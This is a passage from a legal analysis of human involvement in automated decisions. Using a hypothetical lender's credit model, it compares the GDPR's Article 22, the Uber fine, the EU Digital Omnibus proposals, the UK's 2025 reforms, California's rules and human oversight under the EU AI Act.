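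The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these automated decisions, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since ended both violations, according to the EDPB.

The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion here. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum. The published summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the missing information, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was for the lack of human involvement.

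Uber called the fine disproportionate. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber argued few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of the period and one reason for deactivation, and it excludes all drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own total, so Uber's claim is hard to assess.

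The company also said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. This may be relevant to how serious the effect was, but it does not mean that a human was involved in the original suspension. For example, a driver suspended on Friday evening has already lost the weekend's income by the time an employee reviews the case on Monday.

Uber and the authority disagree about the facts of permanent deactivations. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated them. But according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, Uber says it *no longer* permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. Both statements are journalists' paraphrases, so the difference may mean little.

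Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The same French complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024, which Uber is also contesting. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation.

The fine is a strong reason not to leave suspensions to software alone. It offers less guidance to a company that employs reviewers, because the authority found no human involvement and so did not have to decide how much would be enough. The 2023 ruling is more useful to such a company, whose first practical problem is usually how many reviewers to hire.

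### What 4.5 minutes and 15 minutes prove

If the lender's five employees each work 150 hours a month, slightly less than the 160 assumed earlier, they have 45,000 minutes in total. That gives them 4.5 minutes to review each of the 10,000 applications, or 15 minutes each if they review only the 3,000 refusals.

An average of 4.5 minutes per decision looks like rubber-stamping but does not prove it, because the employees may spend longer on some decisions than on others. If they spend one minute on each of the 7,000 approvals, they have 38,000 minutes left for the refusals, or almost 13 minutes each. The two arrangements are then much closer than the averages suggest. One minute is probably too short for meaningful involvement in an approval, but that matters only if Article 22 covers favourable decisions, which is disputed.

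The 15 minutes, however, are a maximum, because the calculation leaves no time for meetings, training or sick leave. If one of the five employees is away for the month, the average falls to 12 minutes, and if recording each review takes three minutes, only nine are left for thinking about the case. In a month with 4,500 refusals, a full team would have 10 minutes for each, including the time to record the review.

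Fifteen minutes may be plenty to check a missed payment against a bank statement but too little to telephone an applicant about a gap in their income. In the Austrian energy case, the authority assumed that a manual credit check takes 30 minutes. At that rate, checking the 3,000 refusals would take 1,500 hours, or ten employees, and checking all 10,000 applications would take 5,000 hours, or about 33 employees.

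Staffing figures of this kind can therefore rule out meaningful involvement but cannot establish it. If the lender had one employee for 10,000 applications, each would get 54 seconds, and no court should believe that somebody had considered all the relevant data. With 15 minutes available, serious review is possible, but an employee might still spend 20 seconds on each file and the rest of the day on other work. The lender's system would provide better evidence, such as how long each file was open, which documents the employee looked at and what reason they gave.

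### Three doubtful reviewers

Suppose the lender's logs show that its analysts spend the full 15 minutes on each refusal and have never reversed one. They may be deferring to the model, or the model may be right. The number of refusals reviewed helps distinguish these explanations. If one refusal in 100 deserves reversal and the analysts catch every such case, the chance of finding none in 50 files is about 60%. In 3,000 files, it is practically zero. Even if only one refusal in 1,000 deserves reversal, the chance of finding none in 3,000 files is only about 5%.

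A perfect record of agreement over 3,000 refusals means either that the model makes extremely few mistakes or that the analysts are missing them. The lender could find out which by inserting test files, such as 50 applications that the software marks as refused but experienced staff agree should be approved. If the analysts confirm all 50 refusals, their involvement is hard to describe as meaningful, whatever their job description says.

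Setting a target reversal rate would be a poor solution. If the lender told its analysts to reverse 5% of refusals, they would reverse 150 a month whether or not the applicants could repay. The Dutch draft requires reviewers to overrule the algorithm when warranted, so a low reversal rate is a reason to investigate, not a violation in itself.

In a second doubtful case, the reviewer has full authority and plenty of time but sees only the score. The applicant scored 412, and the lender's threshold is 450. Without the application, the reviewer can only repeat the software's comparison of the two numbers or guess that the loan should be approved anyway. This review fails the test under European, Dutch and UK guidance, which all require the reviewer to consider the underlying data.

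The case of an analyst who sees the score next to the full application is less clear. The score is relevant information, and hiding it would sometimes make decisions worse. The difficulty under the SCHUFA judgment is how strongly the analyst draws on it. An analyst who reads the application and records a provisional view before seeing the score can later show that the view was their own. The lender could also measure how often analysts change their minds after seeing the score.

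The third doubtful case is a credit manager who chose the threshold of 450 and never looks at individual applications. That choice greatly affects the number of refusals, but the ICO does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Typing in an applicant's data does not count either if the software then decides.

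Another of the ICO's examples seems to support the opposite conclusion. A business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and its software accepts or rejects cards accordingly. The ICO regards this as a human decision that the software applies. The lender might say the same of its threshold, since a person set the rule and the software compares two numbers.

Producing a score of 412 involves evaluating a person before the comparison is made, whereas reading the type of a payment card does not. No human made that evaluation, so the lender's argument fails for the score. The argument would work better for a rule that refuses loans to anyone under 18, at least under the UK draft. Under the German guide to Article 22 discussed earlier, however, even a simple if-then rule can produce an automated decision, so a company operating in both countries should not rely on the British example.

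Public authorities face a similar problem when software chooses whom to investigate. In advice from October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that Dutch agencies may, without specific legislation, use automated risk assessment to select cases for meaningful human assessment. As a condition, it required agencies to examine and address the risk of discrimination first, and to reassess it periodically. This matters because reviewers see only the cases the software selected. They may clear every innocent person on the list without noticing that most of those people come from the same neighbourhood.

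### Recruitment in 2027

The same weakness affects hiring, where the recruiter usually sees the applications that the software ranked highest. If a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 400 applications, the employer might call the whole process "human-led" because a person decides who gets the job, but the software alone rejects the other 380 applicants.

On 11 November 2026, the EDPB announced automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its sixth coordinated enforcement action. The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework* explains that in such an action, national authorities work on one topic in the same year using an agreed method. Earlier topics include the right of access in 2024 and the right to erasure in 2025.

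The new action will cover tools that screen candidates, including those that use AI. It will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and on the related right of access, which might let a rejected candidate learn whether anyone had read the application. Participation is voluntary. Authorities were to sign up in the weeks after the announcement, and the action will start during 2027.

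## When a decision may be taken without a human

Suppose the lender concludes that five employees cannot seriously review its cases, and lets the model refuse 3,000 applicants a month on its own. In the EU, every refusal breaks Article 22 unless one of three exceptions covers it. The United Kingdom generally permits such refusals but requires safeguards. California also permits them, but a business must give notice before using the software and usually must let people opt out.

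The choice of legal model matters most for applicants who do nothing. An EU lender that decides by software alone, without an exception that allows it, breaks the law even if nobody complains. A British lender may do so as long as it tells people about the decisions and gives them a way to challenge the outcome. A Californian business may use its software on everyone who ignores the notice of their right to opt out.

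### A prohibition or a right to object?

The EU model is this strict only if Article 22 is a prohibition, and the wording leaves that unclear. The article gives people a "right" not to be subject to certain decisions. It appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject, directly after the right to object, which a person has to exercise. It also lacks the explicit language of Article 9, under which the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited". These points support reading Article 22 as a right that applicants have to invoke.

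However, the rest of the article makes little sense on that reading. One exception requires the applicant's explicit consent, but a lender that could lawfully refuse anyone who had not objected would hardly ever need to ask for it. The safeguards would be just as puzzling. An applicant who objected to a solely automated refusal would presumably get a decision from a human. Someone refused under the contract exception can already demand human intervention, so it would make almost no difference whether the exception applied. Recital 71 also says that such decisions "should be allowed" in the three listed cases, which implies that they are not allowed in others.

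In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice read the article as a prohibition, which can be breached even if the person affected does not invoke it. The court gave only brief reasons, but the article's structure supports this reading. A supervisory authority can therefore act against the lender without waiting for a complaint. The applicant also has a right that they can rely on in court.

### The loan under each exception

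The lender will probably try the contract exception first. In its 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party interpreted "necessary" in this exception narrowly. An automated decision is not necessary if the controller has another effective method that intrudes less on privacy. But the Working Party also accepted that the number of cases can make human involvement impractical, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications.

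The lender has a reasonable argument on these terms. At 30 minutes each, reviewing 10,000 applications would take about 33 employees, and the Austrian authority accepted automation for an energy supplier that would have needed about 18. But the lender could let its software approve loans and have people check only the 3,000 refusals, which would take ten employees. It already has five, so a sceptical authority might ask why it can't hire five more.

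The volume argument also makes automation easier to justify for large lenders than for small ones. A small lender with 100 applications a month could check them all in 50 hours, a third of one employee's time, so it could hardly claim that automation is necessary. The large lender can make that claim, although its software affects a hundred times as many people. A firm might even strengthen its case by cutting staff, unless the authority considers how many reviewers the firm could reasonably employ.

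Authorisation by law is less promising for a lender. A statute that only requires lenders to check creditworthiness does not obviously let software refuse the loan. A national law on scoring must itself comply with the GDPR, and in the SCHUFA judgment the Court of Justice expressed serious doubts about whether Germany's provision did.

This exception matters more to public authorities. A benefits office generally needs a statute because it has no contract with claimants, and people who need the money can hardly refuse consent freely. German administrative law, for example, permits a fully automated official decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. Software could calculate a payment from fixed rates, but it could not decide whether a claimant's hardship was severe enough for an exception.

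The third exception is explicit consent, which must be informed, specific and freely given. The lender could add a consent box to its application form, but consent is unlikely to be freely given if the lender rejects everyone who leaves the box empty. It would need to offer applicants a real choice, such as between an instant decision by software and a decision by an employee within a week.

Offering this choice is practical only if most applicants accept automation. If 8,000 of the 10,000 applicants choose the instant decision, the five employees have 22.5 minutes for each of the other 2,000. If only 5,000 choose it, they have nine minutes for each remaining application. The lender may then be tempted to make the human option slow or hard to find, which would undermine the consent of those who chose the instant decision. Applicants can also withdraw consent, so the lender needs a way to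 move a pending case from the software to an employee.

If the model uses sensitive data, Article 22(4) requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, even when the decision is necessary for a contract. A lender can use such data without asking for them, because the bank statements it runs through its model may show payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that information can count as sensitive when it reveals sensitive facts indirectly. The lender could remove these payments before running the model, but it would first have to identify them reliably.

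### What would change about "necessary"

The European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed wording, reprinted in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it meets one of three conditions, which are the same as today's.

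It did propose to remove the word "right" from the first paragraph. EDRi, the network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition. EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, while human intervention became a formality. The new wording would still forbid every decision that meets none of the conditions, because "may … only where" is also a prohibition. But an express right puts a person who wants to challenge a refusal in a stronger position than a rule addressed to companies does.

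The Commission's text also has a drafting problem. It replaces paragraphs 1 and 2 with a single paragraph, but the existing paragraphs 3 and 4 refer to "paragraph 2" to identify which decisions need safeguards and which are subject to the limits on sensitive data. This is probably a mistake, because nothing suggests the Commission wanted to abolish the safeguards, but legislators would have to correct it.

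The larger practical change is to the contract exception, which the proposal would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under the Working Party's interpretation, the lender has to consider human review, and automation is not necessary if human review would work and intrude less. Under the proposal, the lender would only have to show that it needs a decision about the applicant's credit to make the contract, even if an employee could make that decision.

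An accompanying recital would preserve part of the old test. When several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should use the less intrusive one. If two models predict repayment equally well, the lender might therefore have to choose one that uses income and payment history over one that also uses bank statements. The lender would no longer have to compare the model with a human decision-maker.

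The amendment would mostly remove a legal risk for the large lender. It would give the small lender with 100 applications a permission it probably lacks today. Almost every lender has to assess an applicant before making a loan, so the necessity condition would rarely stop lenders from automating refusals. The condition would still exclude a credit agency that has no contract with the person it scores.

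Supporters of the change rightly point out that the test in Article 22 is whether "the decision" is necessary for the contract, which can be read as not requiring its automation to be necessary. It is also hard to plan a product around a test that depends on how many applications arrive each month. But recital 38 calls the amendment a clarification, which understates its effect. If necessity no longer limits automation, applicants must rely almost entirely on the right to a review afterwards for protection, and many refused applicants never ask for one.

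### From the Commission's text to the Council's position

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, examined the proposal in a joint opinion in February 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the Article 22 amendment among the opinion's subjects in its summary, and describes the amendment as a change from a right not to be subject to automated decisions.

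The governments in the Council rejected that change early. The clearest account of their alternative is the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April from the presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings for six months. Their alternative keeps Article 22 as both a ban with a few exceptions and a right of the individual, which is how the Court of Justice interprets it. The presidency wrote that it had considered the joint opinion when drafting, but attributed the new text on Article 22 to demands from several governments.

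However, the note keeps the substance of the Commission's proposal on "necessary". According to the note, under recital 38 a controller relying on the contract exception should not have to show that the decision could be taken *only* by solely automated processing. EDRi and its allies therefore appear to have prevailed on the article's structure but not on the meaning of "necessary", which matters more to the lender's applicants.

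It also matters whether the clarification appears in an article or a recital, because recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but cannot override its articles. Critics of the GDPR object to the Council's drafts for this reason. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council trims the statute and "fattens the recitals", which leaves more power with regulators whose strict interpretations made reform necessary. A lender that relies on the new meaning of "necessary" will still face some risk in court if that meaning appears only in a recital.

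Agreement took longer than the presidency had planned. On 22 June, after governments had received five compromise texts, the presidency asked their ambassadors to approve a negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A group of countries led by Germany then asked for more time, as the industry association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus*, and the item came off the agenda.

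The ambassadors discussed a new compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed on a revised text on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) links the final changes to stronger protection for trade secrets, which Germany had demanded. White's list of the main GDPR amendments in the agreed position includes pseudonymisation, biometric checks and AI training but not Article 22, which suggests that the governments did not return to the Commission's redesign.

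The European Parliament has not adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. The report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). It could still change, and members of Parliament have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the file, as Rijo notes.

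Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection, hopes that Parliament will settle its position in the first quarter of 2027. An adviser to one of its members expects the work to continue beyond February (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only after Parliament has settled its position. A lender designing a system now should therefore assume that the existing necessity test applies, and record why human review would not work.

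### Permission with safeguards in the United Kingdom

The UK has already made a bigger change than the EU is considering. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, anyone who assesses whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. A "significant decision" is one with a legal or similarly significant effect, so the UK has kept the EU's threshold.

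Article 22B contains the remaining restrictions. Software alone may not take a significant decision based even partly on sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented to the processing, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also bars solely automated decisions where the controller relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes, such as preventing crime, for which an organisation need not weigh its interests against the individual's.

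Other significant decisions need no special exception. The British lender still needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data, but it can rely on its legitimate interest in managing credit risk if the applicant's interests do not outweigh it. It does not have to prove that automation is necessary. The small lender with 100 applications may therefore automate its refusals, and a credit agency's lack of a contract with the people it scores is no longer a problem.

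In return, Article 22C requires the lender to give applicants information about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and enable them to contest the result. These safeguards closely resemble the EU's under the contract and consent exceptions. The UK safeguards also cover decisions that a statute authorises, whereas the GDPR leaves the details of the safeguards for those decisions to each country's law.

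British applicants have therefore lost the general rule against automation but kept most of the remedies. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, and other critics argued that this shifts the burden to individuals, who must notice and challenge mistakes. The government replied that the old rules were complicated and discouraged organisations from using even harmless automation, and that the safeguards would continue to protect people. Both claims can be true, because an applicant who understands the refusal letter and asks for a review may be no worse off, while one who throws the letter away has lost a rule that protected them without their having to act.

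Article 22D has also drawn criticism because it lets the Secretary of State decide by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Critics feared that a future minister could declare a token check sufficient, and so remove a whole class of decisions from the rules. The Secretary of State can also specify which decisions have a similarly significant effect, and add to the safeguards.

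The government defended the power as a way to keep up with new technology and changing expectations, and pointed out that Parliament must approve the regulations. That is a weak check, since Parliament can normally only accept or reject such regulations as a whole and seldom rejects them. The power could also help applicants. For example, a minister could specify that an employee who sees only a score is not meaningfully involved, so that applicants would not have to argue the point in court.

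In December 2025, the European Commission renewed its finding that UK law adequately protects personal data, which lets data flow freely from the EU to the UK, even though Parliament had by then passed the Act. The finding requires protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, not identical rules, so it does not mean that the British and EU models protect a refused applicant equally well.

### Officials who act on a computer's advice

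Articles 22A to 22D do not apply in full when an official is meaningfully involved in a decision, but public law may impose a separate duty. In *Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered what a minister had to do before overruling a local council on its schools. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it.

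Some public lawyers argue that this duty of inquiry also binds officials who act on advice from AI. On this argument, a benefits officer whose software marks a claim as probably fraudulent should find out what the warning is based on and how reliable it is for claims of this kind. If the software marked a self-employed woman's claim because her income varies, the officer might need to ask her for invoices before stopping the payment.

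The duty would cover cases that data protection law misses, because it does not depend on whether a decision was solely automated. It also concerns the quality of the official's inquiry, so a department could not satisfy it just by giving someone the power to overrule the software. Its weakness is that English courts generally let the official decide how much to investigate. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have considered the inquiry sufficient, so an officer who asked one sensible question might well satisfy the duty.

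A 2020 Court of Appeal judgment on facial recognition offers some support for the argument. The court found that South Wales Police had breached its duty to consider equality because it had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the details confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. The judgment concerned a statutory equality duty, not the duty of inquiry, but its reasoning would transfer quite naturally to an official who accepts a supplier's score without asking how it works.

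### Notice and an opt-out in California

California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

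The rules define human involvement with a three-part test. The human must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The test resembles the European and British criteria. If a business meets it for every decision, the rules do not cover the technology and do not require the business to give people notice or an opt-out.

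An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, for example by producing a score that serves as a key factor, but the agency dropped this provision. A Californian business can therefore rely heavily on a score in its decisions without triggering the rules, provided that a person analyses each case. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the same score might count as an automated decision in itself.

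The opt-out applies to "significant decisions", which provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The rules exclude advertising. Although they list lending, the hypothetical lender would be largely unaffected, because the underlying Act exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial privacy. This includes most of what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan. The underlying Act also binds only businesses above certain thresholds, so it does not cover a state benefits office.

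Suppose a large property company uses software to assess rental applications. Before using it, the company must notify applicants, explain the software's purpose and how it works, and tell them how to opt out. If an applicant opts out before processing begins, the company may not use the software on their application. If they opt out later, it must stop within 15 business days.

The company doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets the applicant appeal to a human. The reviewer must understand the software's output, consider what the applicant submits and have the authority to overturn the decision. The company must also explain how to appeal and make the process easy to use.

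Many businesses will probably prefer offering an appeal to offering an opt-out, because it should produce less work. The property company's staff would have to assess 100 applications by hand if one applicant in ten opted out, but only 20 if one refused applicant in 20 appealed. The exception therefore moves the Californian model towards the British one, in which software decides first and a human reviews the decision on request, and applicants lose the chance to keep the software out of the decision.

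Employers and educational institutions can sometimes omit both. A business need not offer an opt-out for hiring or admissions if it uses the technology solely to assess a person's ability to do the work or complete the course, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers the allocation of work and pay. A rejected job applicant may therefore have no way to reach a human under these rules, whereas an EU employer would need one of the three exceptions to make the same rejection.

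Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules separately require risk assessments.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would let people appeal adverse AI decisions to a human where technically feasible, but in 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to June 2026 to allow time to revise it. Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed, but it does not require a human reviewer because the president vetoed that requirement in 2019.

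## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates software, while the laws compared so far mostly regulate decisions about individuals. Its oversight rules cover only high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the Act as a product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR enshrines people's rights directly. The Act's oversight rules therefore give a wrongly refused loan applicant little basis for a challenge, but they require that someone at the lender be able to notice when the model goes wrong and switch it off.

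### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 sets requirements for the system itself. The provider, the company that develops the system and places it on the market, must meet them. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as of July 2026, lists five things the system must enable overseers to do.

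Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies. Suppose a lender's model learned mostly from salaried employees, and after an update it refuses 45% of self-employed applicants instead of 30%. An overseer will probably miss this change unless the software displays refusals by type of employment, and will struggle to explain it unless the provider has disclosed the gap in the training data.

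Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it has little influence over whether an analyst remains sceptical after reviewing fifty files.

The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. An analyst can't do this with a credit score of 412 without knowing whether it corresponds to an 8% or a 25% risk of default. Article 14 mentions the interpretation tools and methods "available", so it doesn't clearly oblige a provider to invent a way of explaining each score.

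Overseers must be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If the lender's software sends refusals instantly, nobody has a chance to override them, but an analyst could still reverse one the next day. Article 14 appears to allow this because it includes reversal, but the analyst's review would come too late to count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft guidance.

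Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. For a lender, a safe state might mean that new applications wait for an employee to review them, because refusing every applicant while the model is stopped would do more harm than good.

The provider must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and its measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It can build the measures into the software, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. None of the five points requires a human to look at every application.

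### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 is stricter about systems that recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. If a stadium lawfully uses such a system and it matches a visitor to a banned fan, staff may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

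The word "separately" matters because two reviewers who check a match separately are less likely to both confirm a false one. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If one reviewer sees the other's answer and simply agrees, the rate stays at one in ten. The actual rate will usually lie in between, because a blurred image can mislead both.

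EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these settings can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception applies where a mistake may do the most harm. Article 26 limits this harm by barring police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, such as from recorded footage.

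### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the lender, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These criteria resemble those for meaningful human involvement, but they do not include time, unless "support" covers it. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so one overseer for 10,000 applications might be enough if the provider's measures require no more.

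The 2026 amendment did not change this duty, but it softened the related duty on AI literacy. Organisations that provide or use any AI system must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A lender cannot rely on this softer rule for its overseers, who must have the necessary competence.

The lender must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. A financial institution subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, but it still has to appoint competent overseers.

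Deployers of a high-risk system must tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them. A loan applicant should therefore be told that a model is used even if an analyst makes the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR does not guarantee this. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

### Building the model or buying it

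The AI Act defines roles by who supplies a system and who uses it. These roles do not correspond exactly to those in the GDPR, which are the controller, who makes the decisions about personal data, and the processor, a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf.

If the lender builds its own model, it is the controller, the deployer and the provider. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, an organisation is a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The lender would therefore still have the provider's duties if it paid a contractor to write the code. It must design the system for oversight, appoint the overseers and, in effect, write instructions for its own staff.

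If the lender buys the model, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer and controller. The vendor's role under the GDPR depends on what it does with the applicants' data. If it runs the model on its own servers for the lender, it is a processor. If the lender installs the software and the vendor never has access to the data, the vendor is neither controller nor processor, though it still has all of a provider's duties under the AI Act. If the vendor uses the data to improve a product it sells to others, it is probably a controller for that purpose.

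The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a deployer becomes a provider when it meets the criteria in Article 25(1) of the Act. For example, the lender would meet them if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or bought a model that predicts who will respond to an advert and used it to predict who will repay a loan.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, then requires the original vendor to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. These duties do not apply if the vendor had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A lender that ignores such a restriction may have to design oversight for a model whose weaknesses it cannot discover.

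The Act's roles are harder to assign in credit scoring. A credit agency that runs its own scoring model is both its provider and its deployer, and under the SCHUFA judgment it may also make a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank that receives only the score might argue that it doesn't use the AI system and so has no duty to oversee it. If that argument succeeded, the people overseeing the system would work for the agency, not for the bank that refuses the loans.

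### Article 14 and Article 22 compared

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 (with Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | A high-risk system, even if a human makes the final decision |
| **Who is bound** | The controller | The provider, for design; the deployer, for staffing and use |
| **What the human does** | Reviews an individual decision and can change it | Monitors the system, interprets its output, and can override or stop it |
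| **At what moment** | After the decision, on request, under the contract and consent exceptions; meaningful involvement before it takes effect keeps the case outside the article | Throughout the period of use; for remote biometric identification, also before anyone acts on a match |
| **Maximum fine** | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

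For smaller companies, the AI Act caps fines at whichever amount is lower, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which are slightly larger than medium-sized firms. If the lender is a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, it risks at most €3 million under the AI Act and €20 million under the GDPR. The GDPR also gives individuals a right to claim compensation, which the AI Act does not. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the Commission dropped a proposed AI liability directive, which would have made such claims easier to prove, from its work programme in February 2025.

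### Four systems at one lender

Both articles cover the credit model that refuses 3,000 applicants a month by itself. The lender needs an exception under Article 22, must review refusals on request if it relies on contract or consent, and must have someone oversee the model. If one of its five employees oversees the model and the other four each work 150 hours a month to handle a total of 150 requests, they still have four hours per request. The lender needs both oversight and review, because being able to stop the model doesn't give an applicant a hearing, and an employee who reviews only complaints may never see a pattern among applicants who don't complain.

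Suppose the lender replaces the model with one rule, written by a credit manager, that refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income. Article 22 probably still applies, because the software evaluates the applicant's finances and no human takes part. The AI Act probably doesn't apply, because an AI system, in the definition quoted in SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and this software only compares two numbers as instructed.

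Software that runs on hand-written rules can still fall under the Act. The 2026 amendment added a list of AI types for the bodies that certify systems, and it includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The list doesn't change the Act's definition of an AI system, but it suggests that a lender with several hundred interacting rules should not assume its software is exempt.

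The lender's hiring software falls under the AI Act but not Article 22 of the GDPR. It scores 40 applicants, but a recruiter reads every application and forms a view before looking at the scores, so the recruiter makes the decision. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the software must allow effective oversight, and the lender must appoint competent overseers and inform the applicants. A rejected applicant may also have a right to an explanation under the Act.

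The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they do not materially influence decisions, but never if they profile people, as this system does. According to Bauer, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn its output in practice.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't normally cover a fraud flag that only places a file in an investigator's queue, because the flag has no significant effect on the customer. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't normally cover it either, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so the lender needs a legal basis for the check. If the software then freezes accounts automatically, Article 22 is likely to apply, but Article 14 still won't, because it applies according to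 the type of use, not the severity of the effect on an individual customer.

### Can supervision protect people better than a human in every decision?

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that it sometimes can, depending on what happens if the human does nothing. An analyst is a gate if no refusal goes out until the analyst clicks "confirm", and a switch if the refusals go out at six o'clock unless the analyst objects.

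The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require a gate, meaning a person who takes part in every decision, since it concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But an analyst in that role can confirm every decision without reading it. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Under this definition the overseer is a switch, who can intervene but need not take part in every decision. They conclude that a well-designed switch under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than a gate that is only a formality.

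The argument succeeds if the jump from 3,000 to 4,500 monthly refusals described earlier happens because an update makes the model read some annual incomes too low. If each of the 10,000 applicants independently had a 30% chance of refusal, the monthly total would have a standard deviation of only about 46. A prepared overseer would therefore see, perhaps within days, that a rise of 1,500 was not due to chance, and would stop the model. Analysts who confirm whatever they see would confirm all 4,500 refusals.

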